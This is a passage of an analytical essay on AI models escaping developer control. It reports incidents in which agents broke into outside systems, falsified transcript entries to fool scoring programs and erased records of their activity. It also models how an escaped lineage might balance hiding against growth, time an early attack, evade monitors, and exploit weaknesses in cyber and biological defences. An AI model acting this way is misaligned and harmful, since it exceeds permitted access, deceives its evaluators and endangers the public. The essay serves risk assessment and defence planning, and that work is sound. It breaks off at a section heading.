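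Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had also broken into outside systems. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had missed in the first search. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

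| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over the internal software service | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April (earliest case) | 24 July | 3 to 4 months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | about 7 months |

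A worm that doubled every three days would become eight times as large in nine days. In three months it could double thirty times, so it would run out of vulnerable devices long before anyone noticed it. An actual lineage might go unnoticed for longer than the agents in the table, because their developers had complete records of what they had done, whereas an escaped AI would leave only scattered traces on other people's computers. But it might also be caught sooner, because the developers had not been watching these tests closely, and a worm that took over millions of devices would be far more conspicuous than one agent reading a database.

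In July, Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had detected the intrusion. Detection was faster at PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Its automatic checks removed a malicious program about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it during its test, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it.

Outside investigators continued to find traces of OpenAI's agents after July. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents had used at least 12 more websites as message boards. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) adds evidence that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as late as September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley,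 2026) reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security took only days to trace what agents had done on 55 websites between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents collected was public, but the investigators also found signs that the agents had tried to erase records of their activity. Outsiders can reconstruct a great deal once they know what to look for, but here they started looking months late.

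None of these agents were hiding from a search for an escaped AI. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the OpenAI transcripts it examined, and whenever the agents explained why, they were trying to fool the scoring program rather than a person. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. An AI that expected people to hunt for it would presumably try harder to hide what it was doing.

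Monitoring has also improved since. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Both kinds run on Anthropic's own systems, so they could help stop an AI from escaping but could not track one already running elsewhere.

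### Chips inside the company

The easiest large supply of chips for an AI to reach may be the one it already runs on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments inside four leading companies. For this pilot study, METR saw unpublished information about how the companies used their models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The study covers only the four weeks to 16 March, before the Hugging Face affair and before several stronger models existed.

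Even a small deployment of this kind could have a lot of computing power. A thousandth of a 100,000-H100 cluster is 100 chips, which together can do as much calculation as a million TV boxes and are linked by fast connections. The agents would not need to earn money, pass an identity check or infect anything. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours points out that companies are also working towards putting AI in charge of developing the next generation of models. If agents start most of the jobs on a cluster, an unauthorised job may be harder to spot.

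Agents with these chips could prepare for an escape, for example by training a smaller model to run well on the hardware available outside. Companies keep buying chips, so a thousandth of a cluster will provide more computing power in a few years than it does now. This is one reason a late escape could be more dangerous than an early one, unless companies learn to account for their chips more strictly as they buy more.

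### Hiding, growing or acting early

Some invented numbers illustrate Turchin's conflict between growth and concealment. Suppose each machine a lineage uses has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of exposing the whole lineage. The lineage will then get 10,000 machine-days of work on average before somebody notices it, however it spreads them out. With ten machines, it would last about 1,000 days. If it started with one machine and doubled every three days, it would typically last about a month and reach some 2,300 machines.

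Hiding therefore gives the lineage more calendar time but no more total computing. On TV boxes, 10,000 machine-days would be worth one day on an H100, which costs $60 to rent. On H100s, 10,000 machine-days would be about a nine-hundredth of the training run assumed earlier. To finish that run unnoticed, the lineage would need each H100's daily chance of discovery to be only about 1 in 9 million. If defenders became ten times better at noticing individual machines, the fast-growing lineage would reach about 230 machines instead of 2,300, but it would be stopped only ten days sooner.

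Whether the lineage should stay small or grow depends on what it plans to do. If it plans to upgrade by downloading newer models, extra time helps it a lot, because better models will appear while it waits. A lineage with ten good machines and no plans to do research might stay small for years and still keep up with open-weight models. If it wants to train a successor or run an enormous fraud, it needs many machines at once and has to accept a greater risk of discovery.

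In reality, the chance of discovery will vary by day and by machine. Defenders might notice a hundred infected machines and mistake them for ordinary criminal activity, or they might recognise one machine as part of the escape and use its records to find all the others. They may also fail to remove machines they have noticed. Cloud companies could roughly measure the risk of discovery by letting a developer run harmless test agents on their servers, with the consent of senior staff but without telling the security teams. If the developer varied the number of machines and how active each one was, the results would show how quickly the risk rises with the number of machines. None of the experiments or incidents above measured this.

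So far we have assumed that the lineage wants to last, but an escaped AI that expects to fall behind has a reason to act early. Historians and political scientists describe a similar motive for preventive war, in which a declining country attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose an AI escapes with 1.4 times the capability of the defenders' AI, which doubles in capability every six months, and that the escaped AI must at least match the defenders' AI to cause a catastrophe. If the escaped AI doesn't improve, the defenders will overtake it in three months. If it later switched to open-weight models, it would keep pace with the defenders but never get ahead of them again. Its best chance would be in those first three months, when it would also have the fewest machines.

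In the race model, a lineage becomes less dangerous each year if the defenders outgrow it. That is less reassuring if the lineage knows it is losing ground, because it will not wait. It might attack while it still can, or go after the defenders' research to slow them down. It might also try to bargain with its developer early, when it would have more to offer. Defences that only become strong enough a year after an escape would not help against a lineage that acted in the first month.

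Attacking early also has drawbacks for the lineage. In its first weeks it would have little money, few computers and no experience of the institutions it was up against, and a failed attack would reveal its existence to everyone. An AI that foresaw this might put off escaping, since inside the company it has better hardware and its developer may keep upgrading it.

A fixed threshold reverses the lineage's incentives. Each new open-weight model would bring it closer to the threshold, so it would do best to stay small, avoid attention and wait, even if it had escaped early. The defenders' main protection would be to find it before the models it could download became good enough.

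## Whether stronger defenders make a catastrophe harder to cause

A lineage that starts below a relative threshold and grows more slowly than the defenders never reaches that threshold. But even a slow lineage eventually reaches a fixed threshold, unless somebody removes the lineage first. For example, a lineage whose capability starts at 25 and doubles every year passes a fixed threshold of 80 after about 20 months, whether the best defending AI is at 200 or 2,000 by then. The case for worrying less about late escapes therefore depends on how much the defenders' progress raises the threshold.

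### The case that good AI would not be enough

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that stronger defenders might make a catastrophe only slightly harder to cause. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Byrnes expected that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios, for four reasons. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust the good AGIs enough to use them fully. The defenders may lack resources. They would also have to prevent bad AGIs from arising.

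Byrnes doubted better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That left three drastic options: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, defending the world with friendly AGIs that people could not correct, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thought people were unlikely to carry out any of them.

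Attack can be easier than defense because a city's defenders have to keep its water, electricity, hospitals and food supply working every day, while an attacker can choose one target and a convenient moment. The law also restricts defenders more. A lineage can run on stolen servers and pay people with stolen money, but a defender usually needs the owner's consent or a court order to access someone else's machine, and a foreign government's help if the machine is abroad. The law does give defenders some advantages, since police can seize computers and courts can make a cloud company hand over its records.

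Having several routes to a catastrophe also helps the attacker. Suppose each route has three defences, and each defence fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, an attack by one route succeeds only 0.8 per cent of the time, but a lineage that could try ten such routes would have a 7.7 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If one route had no working defences, good protection on the other nine would make little difference. The overall threshold for catastrophe is the lowest of the thresholds for the routes, so a relative threshold in computer security would offer little protection if the threshold in biology were fixed and low.

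### Thresholds that rise part of the way

Most thresholds are probably somewhere between fixed and relative. Let ε (epsilon) be the number of times the threshold doubles each time the defenders' capability doubles. A fixed threshold has an ε of 0 and a relative one has an ε of 1. If the defenders' capability grows at rate *g*, the threshold grows at rate ε*g*, and a lineage growing at rate *h* reaches it after a time

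*t* = ln(threshold ÷ lineage's capability, both at escape) / (*h* − ε*g*)

as long as it starts below the threshold and *h* is larger than ε*g*. The table applies this to the slow lineage from the race model, which doubles every 12 months while the defenders double every 6. It starts at a quarter of the threshold.

| ε | Threshold doubles every | What happens to the slow lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | never | Reaches the threshold after 2 years |
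| 0.25 | 2 years | Reaches it after 4 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | Stays at a quarter of it |
| 1 (relative) | 6 months | Falls to a sixteenth of it after 2 years |

A threshold that rises only half as fast as the defenders' capability is thus enough to hold off this lineage indefinitely, but not to make later escapes less dangerous. If another AI escapes two years later with the same starting ratio, both it and the defenders are 16 times as capable as their predecessors. With an ε of 1, the threshold is also 16 times as high, so the date of escape makes no difference, as in the race model. With an ε of 0.5, the threshold is only 4 times as high, so the second lineage can cause a catastrophe on the day it escapes.

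If the starting ratio and growth rates stay the same, later escapes are less dangerous only if ε is above 1, because the threshold then rises faster than the defenders' capability. If ε is below 1, later escapes are more dangerous.

### When more investment favours defence

ε can rise above 1 if defences work much better once they are nearly complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when attacker and defender both invest more. They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go round it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful invasion in 1940 took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think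 it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They found the same pattern in a simple model of software flaws. A system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently and at random. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, and the expected number of these is

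*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who finds equally many | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | No number is enough |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both helps the defender, because few flaws are left that the attacker could find and the defender would miss.

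The last column can serve as a rough threshold for a break-in. When the defender goes from finding 10 flaws to finding 50, its effort rises fivefold but the threshold less than doubles. Going from 50 to 90 raises the threshold fivefold with less than twice the effort. In this model ε equals *D*/(*N* − *D*), which passes 1 when the defender has found half the flaws. Stronger defenders could therefore make late escapes more dangerous for years before they start to make them less dangerous.

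Real software is harder to search completely, because new code brings new flaws and a more capable AI may notice kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to look for, which in effect raises *N*. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out new flaws, but they point out that defenders would have to find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. However, two AI systems may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders because a lineage running the same model as the defenders would tend to find flaws they had already repaired.

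The pattern also depends on defences that can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defences can, because interceptors miss and would get in each other's way if there were enough of them to form a wall. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90 per cent of them hit, an attack with 10 missiles gets 1 through. An attack with 1,000 gets 100 through, even though the defender has fired 100 times as many interceptors. In such cases, investment by both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

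History is only slightly reassuring. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, pointed out that deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting, but objects that deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Nuclear weapons, for example, made destroying a city far easier than protecting one, yet they have killed few people since 1945, largely because of deterrence. Deterrence might not work on an escaped lineage.

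### Computer security

Computer security has the best evidence, and attackers have recently improved very fast. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. In April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company, the network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had planted a way in. The new network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

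| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. At the median cost, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute also reported that the models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, doing original security research that it had not seen on its earlier networks. This suggests that *N* grows as models improve.

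Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Most importantly for escapes, it had automatic security controls but no security team. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours, which might have given a good team time to notice the attack and stop it.

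Tests on a static network can show how quickly attackers are improving, but not whether the threshold for causing a catastrophe rises as defenders improve. A good enough attacker will probably defeat any fixed defence eventually. The threshold can rise with defenders' abilities only if they keep improving the network with their own AI.

Some targets are still too difficult for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular rated easy and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 30 per cent of the medium challenges, so Irregular's ratings may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge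 is for AI.

#### Faster repairs

Defenders have used AI to find and repair software flaws quickly. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At that point, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks that used such flaws.

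Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It partly blamed cheap and capable open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that the attackers had used no new weaknesses. Many organisations had left well-known ones in place, so the attackers did not need to find any that defenders had missed.

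A patch protects a system only once it is installed. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Finding flaws faster can make this problem worse for a while. If developers publish 100 patches a month and an organisation takes a month to install each one, its systems have about 100 publicly known, unpatched flaws at any time. If developers publish 1,000 a month and the organisation gets no faster, there are about 1,000. The flaws already existed, but attackers can now read about them. Most may be of little use to an attacker, but AI makes it easier to check which ones are useful. The NCSC has responded by asking IT teams to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

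Installation is slow partly because a bad patch can shut down the system it is supposed to protect. David Chismon of the NCSC thinks this is one reason why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which makes its task easier to automate, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending AI often gets no clear sign of whether it has succeeded, and its mistakes can disrupt a working business, so a person has to weigh each action. Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, although the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

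Defenders also need models that will respond to their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI offered vetted security companies a specialised model that responded to 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's general model responded to 1.5 per cent, and the version for a wider group of approved defenders responded to 2 per cent, so most of the benefit went to those with the higher level of access.

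#### How the threshold behaves

In computer security, the capability an attacker needs to cause a catastrophe seems to depend on the target. Where developers search their software thoroughly for flaws and organisations install repairs at once, this threshold could rise as fast as defensive AI improves, or faster. For everyone else it is close to fixed, because an attacker only needs to be able to use a published flaw, and AI has made that easy.

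A lineage that needs servers or money can choose the weakest targets in the world, so the strongest defences elsewhere will hardly slow it down. But to shut down a particular country's electricity grid, it would have to beat that grid's own defences. Better defensive AI may therefore do much more to make the final attack harder than to limit the lineage's growth beforehand.

Two measurements would help show whether ε is rising or falling. The first would estimate how many flaws remain in an important program. Two teams would search it separately with different AI models and compare their lists. If one team found 60 flaws, the other found 50, and 30 were on both lists, the program would probably contain about 60 × 50 / 30, or 100 flaws. Together the teams would have found 80 of them, well past the halfway point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The estimate would be too low if the models tended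 to find the same flaws, so the comparison would have to be repeated with each new generation of models.

The other measurement would give one copy of a model a fixed budget to repair and guard a network like Zero Energy, then have another copy attack it. Repeating this with different budgets would show how much an attacker has to spend for each dollar of defence. If that ratio rose from one generation of models to the next, the threshold would be rising faster than the defenders' capability. The institute plans to test attacks from outside its network separately from attacks that start inside, and doing the same would be useful here.

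### Biology

Protection against disease can also improve suddenly once it is nearly complete. Suppose each person with a new disease infects six others on average. Without protection, the disease would eventually reach almost everyone. If masks and air filters cut the number to two, the disease would still reach about 80 per cent of people. If they cut it below one, the outbreak would die out. The last part of the protection therefore matters much more than the first, as with the wall.

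Buterin estimated that combining clean air, quick warnings and stronger immunity would cut transmission 18-fold, which would be more than enough to stop this disease. But most of this defense consists of physical goods. However clever the defenders' AI is, somebody has to manufacture the air filters, install them in millions of buildings and replace them when they wear out. Masks, tests and vaccines need factories, raw materials and people to distribute them.

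Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between. An AI that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved at most two days out of eleven months. AI might also speed up trials and help run factories, but seeing how people's bodies reacted and getting machines delivered would still take time.

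Those delays can be disastrous in an outbreak. If cases double every five days, 100 cases become about 100 million in 100 days. So defences that governments have installed before a lineage escapes are far more useful than ones their AI could invent afterwards.

Besides intelligence, a lineage would also need a laboratory, materials and people to do the work, and it would have to hire or deceive those people without raising suspicion. These obstacles probably keep the threshold well above what biological knowledge alone would suggest. Companies that make DNA to order can help by checking what customers want it for, although a lineage could look for a supplier that does not check. But if automated laboratories become common and accept orders online, a lineage will need fewer human helpers, and the threshold could fall even as the defenders' AI improves.

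Over months, the biological threshold looks nearly fixed. Over many years it could rise a great deal, but this would depend on what people had built and not directly on how capable their AI was. A later escape would be less dangerous if governments had by then installed air-cleaning equipment in public buildings and stockpiled protective equipment. If they had not, it would probably be more dangerous, since the escaping AI would be better at biology.

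Governments could test this with regular drills. Each drill would start with a description of an imaginary disease and measure how long it took to deliver suitable masks, tests or treatments to a million people. If the time fell sharply with each generation of AI, smarter defensive AI would be raising the threshold for causing a catastrophe. If the time stayed about the same, the only way to raise the threshold in time would be to build the defences in advance. Governments could also place harmless test orders with DNA suppliers to find out what share of them carry out proper checks.

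### Acting against the lineage directly

If protecting every target is too difficult, defenders could try to destroy the lineage instead. Besides hunter/killer AI, Vermeer's RAND report considered two cruder methods: shutting down parts of the global internet, and detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area.

Shutting down the internet or using an electromagnetic pulse doesn't become much more effective as the defenders' AI improves. A lineage cut off from the internet could keep running on the computers it already had and spread again when the connection returned. During the shutdown, the defenders would have trouble sending patches or comparing findings. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the lineage's hardware, but also the electronics of hospitals, power stations and water systems. The pulse might itself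 be a catastrophe, and it would still miss any copy in a protected building or on another continent.

Both methods will probably become harder to use because societies are becoming more dependent on computers and the AI that runs on them. A government might cut off a small region for a day if it was certain that a dangerous lineage was there, but it would be far less willing to disconnect a continent on a suspicion. A lineage that understood this could avoid doing anything alarming enough to provoke a shutdown. Responsible governments would also be reluctant to use Byrnes's drastic options before it was too late.

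A more selective measure is to cut the power to particular datacentres or seize the machines in them. This would work well against a lineage that needed thousands of specialised chips, if defenders knew where it was and the local authorities agreed. It would do little against one spread across household devices.

Hunter AI is the only one of RAND's three options that would clearly improve along with the defenders' AI, so it comes closest to a relative threshold. But even a very capable hunter would need permission to enter most machines, and finding nearly all the copies might not be enough. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would recover from a 99 per cent loss in about 20 days.

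To test a hunter, cloud companies could release harmless self-copying agents of the same generation on a closed network and give the hunter a week to remove them. Later trials would use newer models on both sides. The most important result would be how often the hunter removed every copy.

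## Whether the defenders keep improving and can be relied on

Every comparison so far is based on the assumption that the defenders' AI gets better each year, that the defenders can use it, and that it stays on their side. Any part of this assumption could be false. Governments may halt AI development because it has become too dangerous, companies may keep their best models to themselves, and the AI that hunts an escaped lineage may have the same hidden faults as the AI that escaped.

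### What a pause does to the race

A pause in AI development sets the defenders' growth rate, *g* in the race model, to zero, and a slowdown lowers it. Neither necessarily affects a lineage that is already at large. The slow lineage from that model starts at a quarter of the defenders' capability and doubles every 12 months. Its prospects change a great deal with the defenders' pace:

| Defenders' capability doubles every | What happens to the slow lineage |
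|---|---|
| 6 months | Falls to a sixteenth of their capability after 2 years |
| 12 months | Stays at a quarter |
| 18 months | Catches up after 6 years |
| Never (a pause) | Catches up after 2 years |

A short pause does less damage. If the defenders stopped for one year and then went back to doubling every 6 months, the lineage would reach half their capability during the pause, and a year later it would be back to a quarter.

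The lineage's growth is assumed in the table, but a pause could reduce that too. A small lineage that relied on leaked discoveries and open-weight models would soon stall if the pause covered everyone who supplied them. If the pause left out the companies that publish open-weight models and they kept up their pace, a lineage six months behind would catch up six months into the pause. A pause is therefore most likely to help an escaped lineage if it binds only the leading companies.

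In an online discussion of how dangerous escaped AI would be, one participant thought the danger overrated unless the AI was superintelligent, because it would have to keep up with the leading companies while in hiding. Another largely agreed, but still feared escaped AI because people might want to slow development, which could let it overtake the companies. The second participant guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work.

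The first participant replied that a world able to agree on a pause could also agree to cut off escaped AIs. But cutting them off would be harder than enforcing a pause, because inspectors can find an AI company by its employees and large datacentres, whereas an escaped lineage may run on a few unregistered machines. The chip controls that enforced a pause would probably stop the lineage from training a much better successor, but it might go undetected and could still be running when the pause ended.

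Players in a Washington scenario exercise that started from *AI 2027* lost in another way. An AI openly went rogue, and the players responded by shutting down AI around the world, even unplugging the servers. Securing everything took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with it. Most of them agreed at the end that it would probably find some way to regain power.

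The result depends on what the players believed a superintelligence could do, so it is weak evidence about the odds. But it shows why a shutdown is riskier than a pause in development, because a shutdown takes away the AI that the defenders already have, while a pause lets them keep it. If, for illustration, people without AI were a tenth as capable as people with it, a lineage with a quarter of the defenders' capability would have two and a half times theirs after a shutdown.

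People could stop building stronger AI even if one lineage of escaped AI might still be hiding, as long as the stop also froze what that lineage could download or copy and the defensive AI kept running. Otherwise, fear of a single surviving lineage would become a permanent reason to keep racing, and the race might lead to more escapes.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of buying time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety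 slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although all would gain from cooperating.

One signatory was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By September, he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

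Dario Amodei, who also signed, made a more specific proposal in November. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. The aim is to keep AI from rapidly building one successor after another without human understanding. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

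Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay the dates when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

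| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the first two columns) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so they are not independent. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which is generous. In the same model, the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days.

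The delays are short because research carries on with the previous model. If capability doubles every six months, a model that is 60 days older is about 80 per cent as capable, so the researchers lose little by using it. A fixed wait would slow them more if progress sped up. If capability doubled every month, the older model would be only a quarter as capable.

In the race with a lineage, the total delay is what matters. If capability doubles every six months, 126 days is about 0.7 of a doubling. A lineage that kept growing at its old pace would end up about 1.6 times as capable, relative to the defenders, as it would have been without the waits. If it would otherwise have had a quarter of their capability, it would have 0.4. This could matter in a close race but would not change the outcome in most of the examples above.

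Critics want AI development slowed far more than Amodei does. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier call for pacing to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the lower speed to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. An escaped lineage would matter much more during a slowdown that long, because even the slowest one would have time to collect machines and money. An agreement that missed some supplier of open-weight models could also fail at any point in those years.

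### What slower progress would do to escapes

With slower development, companies would also train fewer new models each year, so there would be fewer chances for one to escape, and any model that escaped by a given date would be weaker. That weakness would make the model less dangerous if the catastrophe threshold is fixed, so every month of delay would help. It would make no difference if the threshold is fully relative, because slower development would lower the escaped model's capability and the threshold equally.

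An intermediate case is the earlier example, in which the threshold rises half as fast as the defenders' capability. In that example, two years of progress made an escaping AI four times as capable relative to the threshold. If development ran at half the speed, two years would make it only twice as capable relative to the threshold.

The other benefit is time to repair things. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might have to pace development so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". OpenAI had just paused its model training after the Hugging Face incident.

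Software flaws can illustrate the effect of this extra time. Suppose each new generation of AI can find 100 flaws that its predecessors missed, and defenders repair 20 per cent of the remaining known kinds each month. Over many generations, the number left unrepaired settles into a cycle that depends on how often new models arrive:

| Time between generations | Flaws left just before a new generation | Flaws left just after |
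|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 69 | 169 |
| 6 months | 36 | 136 |
| 12 months | 7 | 107 |

Slower progress gives defenders time to clear most of the backlog, but each new generation still adds a hundred flaws to it. Even at one generation a year, an AI that escaped on the day its training finished would therefore have many flaws to exploit. If defenders could use the new model for two months first, repairs at the same rate would cut 107 flaws to 68.

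A waiting period could provide those two months. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, rules out using a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It does not rule out security work. If a new model spent its waiting period searching for flaws and writing patches, the wait would slow AI research without slowing defence by the same amount. The benefit would then depend on how fast organisations installed the patches, which has been the slow part.

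According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. These fixes make it harder for an AI to escape from Anthropic, but they don't protect a power company that the AI might attack later.

The effect of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether a lineage has already escaped. Slowing down before any escape does little to reduce the defenders' lead, because no lineage is catching up, and it may prevent the escape altogether. Slowing down afterwards gives a surviving lineage a chance to narrow the gap, unless the slowdown also covers the resources the lineage relies on. Governments may not know which situation they are in, since a well-hidden lineage would look the same to them as no lineage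 at all.

### Models that defenders do not have

Progress in AI helps defenders only once they have the improved models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

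The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but public evidence supports the existence of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face, whose security team had to rely on an open-weight model.

An AI that escaped from a laboratory could thus start ahead of every defender outside it. Suppose that capability doubles every six months, public models are six months behind the best internal one, and open-weight models are six months behind the public ones. The escaped AI would have a starting ratio of 2 against defenders with public models and 4 against defenders with open-weight ones. If the company stopped releasing models but kept improving them, an AI that escaped a year later would have a starting ratio of 8 against defenders with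 public models. This later escape would be much more dangerous, even though the developer's AI had improved on schedule, because *g* would have been zero all year for defenders without access to that AI.

This does not make it safer to release every model, because public release would also arm criminals, and publishing the weights would let any escaped lineage upgrade. Secrecy would not solve the problem either, since an AI can escape without ever being released. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Giving new models early to a few security teams, as OpenAI has begun to do with specialised models, would lower the starting ratio with less risk.

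A developer could also wait until an AI escaped and then lend its best model to defenders. This would give the escaped lineage nothing new, because it would already have that model or something close to it. But the lineage might be most dangerous in its first few weeks, and a bank or power company could not put an unfamiliar AI in charge of its network overnight. For the model to help in time, the developer and defenders would have to agree in advance on who gets access, which requests the model will answer and what it may do without approval. They could also rehearse the arrangement before an escape.

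Companies could help determine the size of the starting ratio by running every internal model on the same security tests as the public ones. For each level of performance, they would publish when an internal model first reached it and when defenders outside the company first had a model that could match it. A growing gap between these dates from one level to the next would show that defenders were falling further behind.

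### Defenders with the same faults

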